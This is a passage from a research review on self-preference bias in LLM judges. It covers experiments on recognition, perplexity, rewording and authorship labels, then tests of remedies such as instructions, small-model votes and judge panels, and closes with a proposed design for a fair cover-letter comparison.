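The figure of 1.22 for self-preference compares the judge with seven others, one of which is its sibling, so

s − f/7 = 1.22

Solving the two equations gives about 1.4 places for s and 1.2 for f. On average, these judges favoured a sibling's answers almost as much as their own. Siblings probably share much of their training, so they may agree about medicine as well as style.

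## Experiments on why judges favour familiar text

A judge may favour its own answers, or a sibling model's, because they share its style or opinions, or because it recognises text like its own. To separate these causes, an experimenter has to vary one and see whether the preference changes. Several teams have tried this by training judges to recognise their own text, rewording the texts, or changing the labels that name the author. Most of these interventions alter more than one thing at once, so the reason for a change in preference may be unclear.

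### Training models to recognise their own summaries

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised 2,000 news articles from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, two collections that include human-written summaries. Each model then saw its own summary beside one by a person or another model and, in separate prompts, had to say which it had written and which it preferred. Each pair was shown in both orders, and the recognition and preference scores are the average probability the model gave its own summary, so guessing would score 0.5.

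GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while the other two models were close to chance. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries from 500 articles, each pair labelled with the correct answer to "which did you write?". This training included no examples of which summary to prefer. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5, including two of the control tasks.

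| Extra training for GPT-3.5 | XSUM recognition | XSUM preference | CNN recognition | CNN preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Find own summary (XSUM) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Find own summary (CNN) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Find longer summary (CNN) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Find summary with more vowels (CNN) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

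Training GPT-3.5 to identify its own summaries made it prefer them, even on the collection it had not trained on. The preference can be attributed to the training because the researchers changed the training themselves. It is less certain that the training had this effect by helping the model recognise its own summaries.

Panickssery and colleagues point out that the models trained on the control tasks follow the same trend as the others, with preference falling when recognition falls. But the prompts for all these tasks were nearly identical except for the question, and all required the answer "1" or "2". A model trained on 500 articles to find the longer summary may keep picking the longer one, whatever the question. A model trained to find its own summary may likewise keep picking it when asked which it prefers. Its preference score would then rise even if recognition played no part in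 how an ordinary judge chooses.

The results for Llama 2 are also less consistent. After training on CNN articles, its recognition score on XSUM rose from 0.51 to 0.56, but its preference score fell from 0.51 to 0.43. Panickssery and colleagues describe their evidence for a causal link between recognition and preference as initial.

### Whether models recognise their own text

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, tested whether models could recognise their own answers to questions modelled on the security questions companies use to verify customers. Ten models wrote questions whose answers should help them identify themselves, such as a request to choose any entity and describe three of its unique powers. All ten then answered the questions without knowing their purpose. The researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer, then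 asked each model to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

No model could consistently identify its own answers. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time, so something must have led GPT-3.5 to the wrong answer. In general, models picked the stronger model's answer, whether or not it was their own. The pattern was much the same when the researchers asked each model which answer it preferred, so the models seem to have picked the answer they judged better even when asked which one they had written.

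Even before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written an XSUM summary correlated with its preference for that summary (Kendall's tau = 0.41). This correlation could arise because the model recognised its own summaries and therefore preferred them, or because it identified whichever summaries it preferred as its own.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tendency in newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Ten models each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. They read all the texts one at a time and chose the author of each from a list of the ten models. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94% of their guesses on short texts and 97.7% on long ones, although GPT and Claude models had written only 40% of the texts. In their reasoning,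 the models often associated high-quality writing with those families.

Models find it harder to recognise their own writing when they see only one text and have nothing to compare it with. Panickssery and colleagues also found weaker recognition when they showed models one summary at a time. The studies therefore conflict partly because they used different tasks. Some models can tell their own text from some rivals' text when they see the two together, but this ability is far from general.

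A judge could favour its own answers without recognising them, because it likes a turn of phrase or an opinion that they happen to contain. Pombal and colleagues compared outputs that nine open-weight judges did and did not recognise as their own, using their ratio in which 1 means no self-preference. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for recognised outputs and 0.72 for the rest. On simple checkable instructions, the figures were 1.16 and 1.09, so recognition made little difference. Both comparisons are correlational, and a judge that mistakes faulty code for good code may also be more willing to claim it as its own.

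### Perplexity as a common cause

A numerical example shows how a preference for low-perplexity text could produce both the shared preference for model text and self-preference. Suppose a person's text has a perplexity of 20 for judge A, model B's text has 8 and judge A's own text has 5. Suppose also that the odds of choosing the machine text over the person's equal the ratio of their perplexities:

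odds of choosing the machine text = perplexity of the human text / perplexity of the machine text

Judge A would choose B's text with odds of 20/8, or 71% of the time, and its own with odds of 20/5, or 80% of the time. If the figures for judge B mirror these, both judges favour machine text, and each chooses its own model's text 9 percentage points more often than the other's. If a sibling model's text had a perplexity of 6, judge A would choose it 77% of the time, which would look like a family preference. Real judges may not follow this formula, but it shows that a judge can produce all three patterns without using authorship.

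Wataoka and colleagues found that most judges favour low-perplexity answers more than people do, which fits this pattern. For each of six open models, they grouped pairs of answers from chatbot conversations by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. When this difference was the same, most of the judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers.

The familiarity explanation predicts this result, but the evidence is correlational because the researchers did not alter any text. Familiar answers may also be clearer or more conventionally organised, and a judge could be responding to that. The analysis also leaves out GPT-4, which had the largest self-preference of the eight judges, because the researchers could not obtain its perplexity values. They added several Llama models, which also favoured familiar text, but could not measure those models' self-preference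 because the conversations included no human verdicts on their answers.

Pombal and colleagues later tested whether self-preference remains when all the texts are familiar to the judge, using the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge. The self-preference ratio was 0.94 on simple instructions and 1.03 on medical answers, so hardly any self-preference was left. On code it was 1.48, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.61. Familiarity therefore may not fully explain self-preference on code, where a model can also misread a problem in the same way when writing and when judging. But familiarity can still vary within that quarter, and a judge's own code could be the most familiar part of it.

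Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having ten models choose from a list of 200 ready-made sentences about a story's events, characters, setting and style. Each model chose 20 sentences and repeated this 30 times. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one.

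Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above other models' selections, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, excluding two judges that gave almost every selection the same few scores. Including those two raised the estimate to 0.18 points, but it was no longer significant when the analysis allowed self-preference to differ between judges.

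Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against familiarity, because a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it. That conclusion is too strong, because they did not measure perplexity, every selection used sentences from the same list, and they shuffled the order of the sentences. A judge that favours familiar wording would have had almost nothing to favour, so we would expect no self-preference in this experiment even if the familiarity explanation were correct. The result is clearer evidence against the idea that a judge favours its own choices simply because it made them.

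### Changing the wording

A stronger test changes the wording of a text but keeps its meaning. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and give a reason for each answer. They then took pairs of answers in which the judge's own was wrong and a competitor's was right, and replaced two words of the judge's reason with synonyms another model had suggested.

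The table shows how four of the judges responded. The first two columns give the share of these pairs in which the judge chose the competitor's correct answer. The last two show how often the judge correctly identified its own text in a separate test.

| Judge | Correct answer, before | Correct answer, after | Own text identified, before | Own text identified, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
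| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Wording has a causal effect on self-preference, because the synonyms are unlikely to have lowered it simply by making the judge's answer worse. Judges reacted much less when the altered answer belonged to another model, and 30 human annotators who compared 500 altered answers with the originals found no difference in quality.

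Mahbub and Feng attribute the effect to weaker recognition, but swapping in a synonym also makes the text less familiar. They took the idea of swapping in synonyms from methods for detecting machine text, which rely on the fact that small changes raise a text's perplexity for the model that wrote it. Mistral's results fit the familiarity explanation better, because it improved more than the other three judges even though it rarely identified its own text to begin with and became only slightly worse at it.

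A small test with computer programs points the same way. Another model rewrote Llama 3.3 70B's faulty programs in a different style without changing what they did. Choosing between its own faulty program and a correct one by GPT-3.5, Llama chose the correct one 23% of the time before the rewriting and 55% after. It recognised its own code about 14% of the time in both cases. However, the 23% and 55% match 5 and 12 out of only 22 programs, and the change was much smaller or absent with some other competing models.

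Wording is not the only cause. Mahbub and Feng next had each judge paraphrase the competitor's correct answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Self-preference should have almost disappeared if wording explained it, but the judges chose their own wrong answers more often and became better at identifying them. The researchers suggest that when both answers share a style, a judge picks the one it agrees with, which is often its own mistake, and can tell which answer is its own because it disagrees with the other.

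To test whether a judge's own wording could outweigh its own opinion, the researchers had the judge write a reason for the competitor's correct option and the competitor write one for the judge's wrong option. The three strongest of the five judges became more likely to choose the correct option over the one they had originally picked. This suggests that their own wording can outweigh their own opinion. It could also mean that stronger models write more convincing reasons, especially for correct options.

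Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous, and compared the judges' DBG scores before and after. They also removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel of models that served as their standard of quality, since it might have favoured its own rewrites.

| Judge | Style | DBG before | DBG after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
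| Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |

Rewriting lowered the scores, but a lower score does not necessarily mean that the judge became fairer. Suppose a weak judge guesses, picking its own answer 50% of the time, while the panel picks that answer 31% of the time. The DBG score is then 19 points. If rewriting makes the two answers more equal in quality and the panel's figure rises to 43%, the score falls to 7 points even though the judge is still guessing. This is a particular concern for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, whose score fell by far the most points. The two largest models had such low scores at the start that theirs fell by only 1.9 and 0.8 points.

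Chen, Wang and colleagues checked whether the rewriting had kept the content by comparing numerical representations of the answers' meaning, and found that they overlapped heavily. This check would probably miss a corrected fact or a dropped caveat. The self-preference that remained after rewriting could come from content, as in Mahbub and Feng's experiment, or from surviving traces of style.

### Labels that name the author

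In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues kept the text the same and changed only what the judge was told about its author. They paired story selections that the judge had rated about equally when it did not know who had made them. The judge then rated each selection twice more, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as another language model's. Half of these labels were false.

Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by an average of 0.43 on the seven-point scale, regardless of who had actually made it. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "rival" label. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six judges scored higher under the "own" label and lower under the "rival" label. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under the "rival" label, while Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised theirs under the "own" label.

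The researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a similar style. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale, and raised the scores for novelty and excitement by similar amounts. It lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12, so the label doesn't make a judge more generous on every criterion.

Because the text stayed the same when the label changed, the label caused the difference in scores. But most judges in the self-preference studies had no information about authorship, so the label effect could explain their choices only if they worked out the authorship themselves. Davidson and colleagues and Bai and colleagues found that models could rarely do this.

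Panickssery and colleagues had tried a similar test by naming the source of each summary, sometimes with the names swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference score for its own summaries fell from 0.73 with correct names to 0.32 with swapped names. On CNN/DailyMail it fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, so GPT-4 still preferred its own summaries there even when they were labelled as another source's. Llama 2's scores barely changed on either dataset.

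A model's name works as an "own" label only if the judge has information about which model it is. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o to match its own name or a rival's with words such as "love" and "hate". On the public website, it favoured GPT over Gemini in 98% of matches. Through the API, the interface that software uses to reach the model, the figure was 53%, which is close to chance. The website probably gives the model an instruction that names it. When the researchers added such an instruction to the API, the figure rose to 94%, and when they told the model that it was Gemini, the figure fell to 0.2%.

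The assigned identity clearly caused the change. But most of these tests concern associations with names, so they are poor evidence about how models judge text they wrote. Lehr and colleagues also found the bias when models evaluated job candidates and proposals for AI technologies that had some connection to the model's assigned identity.

Labelling text as written by a person or by an AI produces a different result. In the Princeton experiment on writing in a given style, Haverals and Martin (2025, *The human-authorship halo*) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one small incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write competing versions. The table shows how often people and 13 AI judges chose the GPT-4 version.

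| | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI judges | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the authorship labels moved people's choices by 13.7 points and the AI judges' choices by 34.3. The original labels named Queneau, which could have favoured the human text, but plain labels of "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had a similar effect on the AI judges. In a second experiment, with 14 models as both writers and judges, the shift was 25.8 points.

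These figures strengthen the stylistic explanation of AI–AI bias. Judges that choose unlabelled machine text are probably responding to the text itself rather than to a belief that an AI wrote it.

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested weaker labels on newer models. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing in four of Popov's own documents from 0 to 10, under filenames such as "Document_from_Claude.md". The label of the judge's own developer did not consistently raise scores. Compared with a rival's label, it raised Gemini's scores by an average of 0.05 points and lowered GPT's by 0.04 and Claude's by 0.10. The effect was larger on some individual documents, with Claude's own label raising its score for one by 0.75 points and lowering it for another by 0.56.

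In a follow-up with 90 machine-written texts, all three judges gave scores 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under AI labels than under human names. Popov also estimated self-preference without authorship labels by predicting each score from the judge's general strictness and the writer's general quality, much as Żatuchin did. GPT scored text from its own family 0.34 points above the prediction and Gemini 0.55 above, while Claude scored its own 0.28 below. Putting the judge's own label on its family's text instead of a rival's label changed the score by only 0.02 points for GPT and Claude and 0.16 for Gemini.

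The text influenced these judges much more than a filename did. The comparison may understate the effect of authorship, because the judges worked through an API and may not have connected the name in the file with themselves. The phrase "your own selection" clearly refers to the judge, which could be one reason Chae and colleagues found a larger and more consistent effect.

### Training on another model's text

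AI judges can also favour models that learned from their output. Developers often train a new model, called the student, on text that an existing model wrote. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favour students trained on text from a model related to the judge. The two count as related if they are the same model, if one descends from the other, or if both belong to the same family.

The judge recognising its own text cannot fully explain this, because the student wrote the answers, although the judge could mistake the student's text for its own. Familiarity is a more natural explanation, since a student that imitates its teacher's phrasing should produce text that the teacher can predict easily. But students can also learn their teacher's opinions and mistakes, and a judge could favour those.

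An experiment can show that training causes the preference only if the student models are otherwise alike. Two students can start as copies of one model and train on the same questions, with answers from different teacher models. If a judge then favours the student trained on its own answers more than outside judges do, it must be responding to something the training passed on. Comparisons between finished commercial models show only a correlation, because those models differ in much besides their training text.

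Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on the same 200,000 conversations, expecting them to write and judge more alike. The training lowered Llama's DBG score from 10.5 points to 2.1, and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. But it may also have made the models more competent judges, which by itself would lower the DBG score of a model that had been guessing.

Pombal and colleagues note that most current models are probably related to some degree, because developers train them on other models' output or on similar data. If so, judges' shared preference for model text may partly be a weak preference for text from related models.

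## Tests of ways to reduce the bias

Researchers have tried to reduce bias in AI judges by changing their instructions, having them judge one quality at a time, and combining the votes of several models. They usually report how far the measured bias fell. A judge that chose at random would show no bias, so a lower figure is an improvement only if the judge can still tell better texts from worse ones.

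### Telling the judge to ignore the author

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies on judges that had favoured their own résumé summaries over human-written ones. The first was an instruction to focus on the quality of the content and not to "consider or infer" whether a person or an AI had written it. The second was a majority vote between the judge and two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. The table gives the style-adjusted gap, in points, in favour of each judge's own summary. The last column is a calculation explained below, not a result from the paper.

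| Judge | Before | With the instruction | With the vote | If the added voters tossed coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 | 36 |

The instruction helped Llama most. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 would still choose their own summaries about 80% of the time. Xu and colleagues think the instruction works by stopping the judge from relying on signs that it wrote a summary. But the instruction also told the judges to focus on content, which could have changed their choices by itself.

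They give no accuracy figures for either remedy. Llama may have paid more attention to content or become less consistent. It may also have started to mark down text that looked machine-written, which would offset one bias with another.

### Adding two small models to the vote

The vote produced lower figures than the instruction for all three judges, but much of that improvement could be noise. If the two added models each voted by tossing a coin, the main judge's own text would win 3/4 of the time when the judge chose it, since it would lose only if both added models voted against it. When the judge chose the person's text, its own text would need both of the other votes, so it would win 1/4 of the time.

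P(own text wins) = 3p/4 + (1 − p)/4 = 1/4 + p/2

The gap between the two texts halves, from 2p − 1 to p − 1/2. Coin tosses would therefore cut GPT-4o's 82 points to about 41. The estimate is rough because the formula applies to raw shares, while the published figures are adjusted for measured quality.

The published gaps are even lower, at 23 to 30 points, but the small models could produce them without good judgement too. When the two small models agree, they decide the result, and when they disagree, the main judge decides. If the small models choose at random but agree 60% to 71% of the time, the formula gives the published gaps. Two models that tend to pick the answer in the same position would agree that often.

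Yang and colleagues found something close to this in one of the two models. On pairs of chatbot answers where one was clearly better, Llama 3.2 3B picked the better one 51% of the time. On pairs of equal quality, it chose the same answer in both orders only about 1% of the time, so it nearly always chose by position. It may have done better on résumés, where it preferred its own summaries by 12 points.

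Random votes also reduce accuracy. By the same formula, if a judge picks the better candidate 90% of the time, adding two random voters would lower the accuracy of the combined vote to 70%. Applicants who wrote their own summaries would lose less to the judge's bias, but more of the decisions would depend on luck.

### Judging one quality at a time

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference by breaking the judge's decision into parts. The judge picks the better of two answers on each of five criteria: relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins at least three is the overall winner. The judge then repeats the process with the order of the answers reversed. The idea is that a familiar style can sway an overall impression more easily than five specific comparisons.

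They tested this on the four judges with the strongest self-preference and report that it reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Much of that reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 30.7 points to about 9. The other three judges' biases must therefore have fallen by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before deciding did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes slightly increased it.

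Asking separate questions must have weakened the judge's preference for its own answers or made the judge less consistent when the order of the answers changed, because the majority vote can't explain the reduction. If a judge favoured its own answer 60% of the time on each quality, independently, its answer would win the majority 68% of the time.

If a judge became less consistent, its measured bias would fall even if its preference for its own answers stayed the same. If order came to decide half of the choices that LongCat had made consistently, its rate of choosing its own answer would fall from 74.1% to about 37% and its baseline from 43.4% to about 22%, so the measured bias would halve. Yang and colleagues say the judges could still identify the better answer in clear-cut pairs about as well as before, so they had not started guessing. But the answers in those pairs differed by at least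 2.5 points out of ten, so the test could miss a decline in the judges' ability to separate closer answers.

### Checking remedies against people's choices

A remedy that makes a judge more accurate should bring the judge's choices closer to people's. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested this with five judges and two sets of chatbot answers. MT-Bench contains ordinary questions and records which answers people preferred. LLMBar pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially attractive one.

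The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the human label. "Swapped" means the judge saw each pair in both orders, and Soumik recorded a tie when its two verdicts conflicted. "Combined" adds a list of criteria and step-by-step reasoning to the swap.

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | Swapped | Combined | LLMBar, plain | Swapped | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
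| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 76.5% |

Judging each pair in both orders produced more ties. Claude's verdicts became ties on 32.8% of MT-Bench pairs, and its agreement with people hardly changed. On LLMBar, every judge's score fell, mainly because the benchmark counts a tie as a wrong answer. If 15% of a judge's verdicts depend on the order, about half of those will be right by chance in a single reading. Turning them all into ties lowers the score by 7.5 points, which is how much Gemini 2.5 Pro lost, even though the judge is no worse at identifying the better answer.

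The combined method made Claude more accurate on MT-Bench and produced ties on only 12.5% of pairs, but it didn't reduce Claude's preference for markdown (the headings, bullet points and bold type common in chatbot answers). Soumik measured this preference on pairs with the same content, as the share of choices for markdown minus the share for plain text. Claude's score rose from 0.68 to 0.73 under the combined method. Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered it to 0.49 and raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0% to 65.2% on MT-Bench and from 74.0% to 87.0% on LLMBar.

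More reasoning can make a judge more accurate and also increase its self-preference. Pombal and colleagues varied how much reasoning Claude Sonnet 4.5 did before judging whether a text followed simple, checkable instructions. From the default setting to the highest, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63. This can happen if reasoning mainly removes the judge's errors about other models' text.

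Other researchers have changed the texts or the judge itself. Chen, Wang and colleagues lowered their measure of self-preference by rewriting both answers in the same style, but here too it is unclear whether the judges became fairer. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) tests steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it judges. The experimenters used a panel of other models to decide when a judge was justified in choosing its own news summary. Steering reversed up to 97% of the unjustified choices, more than prompting or further training did. This would show that the judge had improved only if steering also left the justified choices unchanged.

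### Panels of judges from different developers

A panel can reduce self-preference because each member favours a different model. Suppose that each of five judges chooses any machine text 15 percentage points more often than people do, and its own model's text another 10 points more often. One judge alone favours its own model's text by 25 points. Across the panel, that text's average advantage is 15 + 10/5 = 17 points. Averaging cuts the self-preference from 10 points to 2, but the 15-point preference for machine text remains because every judge shares it.

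A majority vote can make a shared preference larger. If people are evenly split between two texts, and each of five judges independently chooses the machine text 70% of the time, the majority will choose it 84% of the time. A vote would not correct the shared preference for markdown in Soumik's results, where four of the five judges chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average.

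Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five models from different developers on their coding tasks. The table gives the self-preference ratio for each model judging alone and for the panel's majority verdict on that model's code. A ratio of 1 means no extra leniency.

| Model that wrote the code | Judging alone | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
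| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The panel was much less lenient towards GPT-5's code than GPT-5 had been. On the simple instructions, the reductions in bias were small and uncertain, but the panel was at least as accurate as its members, so the reductions didn't come from guessing.

Self-preference alone can't explain GPT-5's remaining ratio of 4.18. The panel passes a failure only if three members do, so at least two models from other developers must have made the same mistake. GPT-5's failures may be harder to spot, and Gemma's easier, which would explain why Gemma's ratio fell well below 1. When every writer had failed a requirement, the judges agreed more than chance would predict about which failures to pass. All those passes were wrong, so the agreement came from shared errors.

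These shared errors limit how much a panel can learn by adding members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on the average correlation between its members' errors:

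effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

The panel's nine judges had errors with a correlation of 0.391, making their votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Even its unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. On a second set of sentences, the best member was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%, though an evaluator would need some correct answers to know which member was best.

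Choosing judges from different developers did little to make their errors less correlated. The average error correlation was 0.39 between model families and 0.44 within them, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that sharing a developer mattered more, but also that more accurate models have more errors in common. A panel made up of each company's best model may therefore be less varied than expected.

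In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate that ten judges gave only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, because they shared errors. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only if these shared errors were ignored. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find errors the judges share and to choose a voting method before applying it to new data.

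Judges can also agree with one another and be wrong. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), models predicted the results of A/B tests, in which companies show different versions of something to different users and measure which does better. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than they agreed with the real results.

If self-preference is the main concern, an evaluator can leave out any judge related to either writer, which removes the bias instead of diluting it. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel of one judge from each of four model families to panels in which a judge shared a family with one of the candidates. The winner changed in 18.5% of comparisons, though some of those changes may come from other differences between the judges. Leaving out related judges does not remove a preference that unrelated judges share.

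### A worked design for a fair comparison

None of the experiments on human, machine and edited text includes all the controls needed to separate the explanations. The following design includes them for cover letters, and researchers could adapt it to other short texts.

The researchers prepare a fact sheet and a job advertisement for each of 100 invented candidates. A person without access to a model writes one letter per candidate. Eight models, two from each of four developers, each write three more letters per candidate, one from the fact sheet, one by rewriting the person's letter, and one by rewriting the model's own letter. All writers and judges of a candidate's letters have the same fact sheet and advertisement.

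All letters are plain text of 120 to 150 words. The researchers return any letter outside that range, whether a person or a model wrote it. Two people then check every claim against the fact sheet, and the writer corrects anything unsupported. Keeping the uncorrected versions would let the researchers measure how much the invented claims had added to the scores.

For each model, the judges make four comparisons:

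- the model's letter against the person's
- the edited letter against the person's
- the edited letter against the model's own letter
- the edited letter against the model's rewrite of its own letter

All eight models judge every pair in both orders, which makes 8 × 4 × 8 × 2 = 512 judgements per candidate and 51,200 in total. The earlier power calculation showed that adding models would improve the estimate of self-preference more than adding candidates would. Recruiters who don't know who wrote the letters compare the same 3,200 pairs. With three recruiters per pair, they make 9,600 choices, which is probably the most expensive part of the study.

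| Step | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same facts for all writers and judges | One writer knew more about the candidate |
| Same length, plain text | The judge likes long or heavily formatted text |
| Both orders | The judge likes a position in the list |
| Check for invented content | The letter won by claiming more than was true |
| Models rewrite their own letters | Any second draft would have done as well |
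| Blind choices by recruiters | The machine letter is better by recruiters' standards |
| Judges from other developers | The judge favours only its own model or family |
| Two models per developer | A family preference looks like self-preference |

Suppose recruiters choose one model's letters over people's 55% of the time. After adjusting for each judge's general preference for machine text, we find that unrelated AI judges choose the model's letters 70% of the time, the model's sibling 74% and the model itself 80%. The recruiters' choices suggest that the letters are slightly better than people's. The 15-point gap between the recruiters and the unrelated judges is a preference the AI judges share, the sibling's additional 4 points are a family preference, and the model's further 6 points are self-preference.

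The second and third comparisons test for a hybrid advantage. If the edited letter also beats the model's rewrite of its own letter, the person's draft added something that a second attempt by the model did not. If AI judges prefer the edited letter but recruiters don't, the advantage comes from the AI judges' preferences.

The researchers should report how often reversing the order of the texts changes each judge's verdict, since a rate above 50% suggests position bias. Awuni and colleagues also advise recording the probability each judge assigns to each text, which would show whether the judges favour familiar text.

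The researchers could then use the same letters to test a remedy. They would choose its wording using half of the candidates and test it on the other half. They would measure the bias, how often the judge agrees with the three recruiters when they all chose the same letter, and how often it makes the same choice when the order of the letters is swapped. Adding random votes to the judge's would lower all three figures, but a remedy that makes the judge fairer should lower only the bias.
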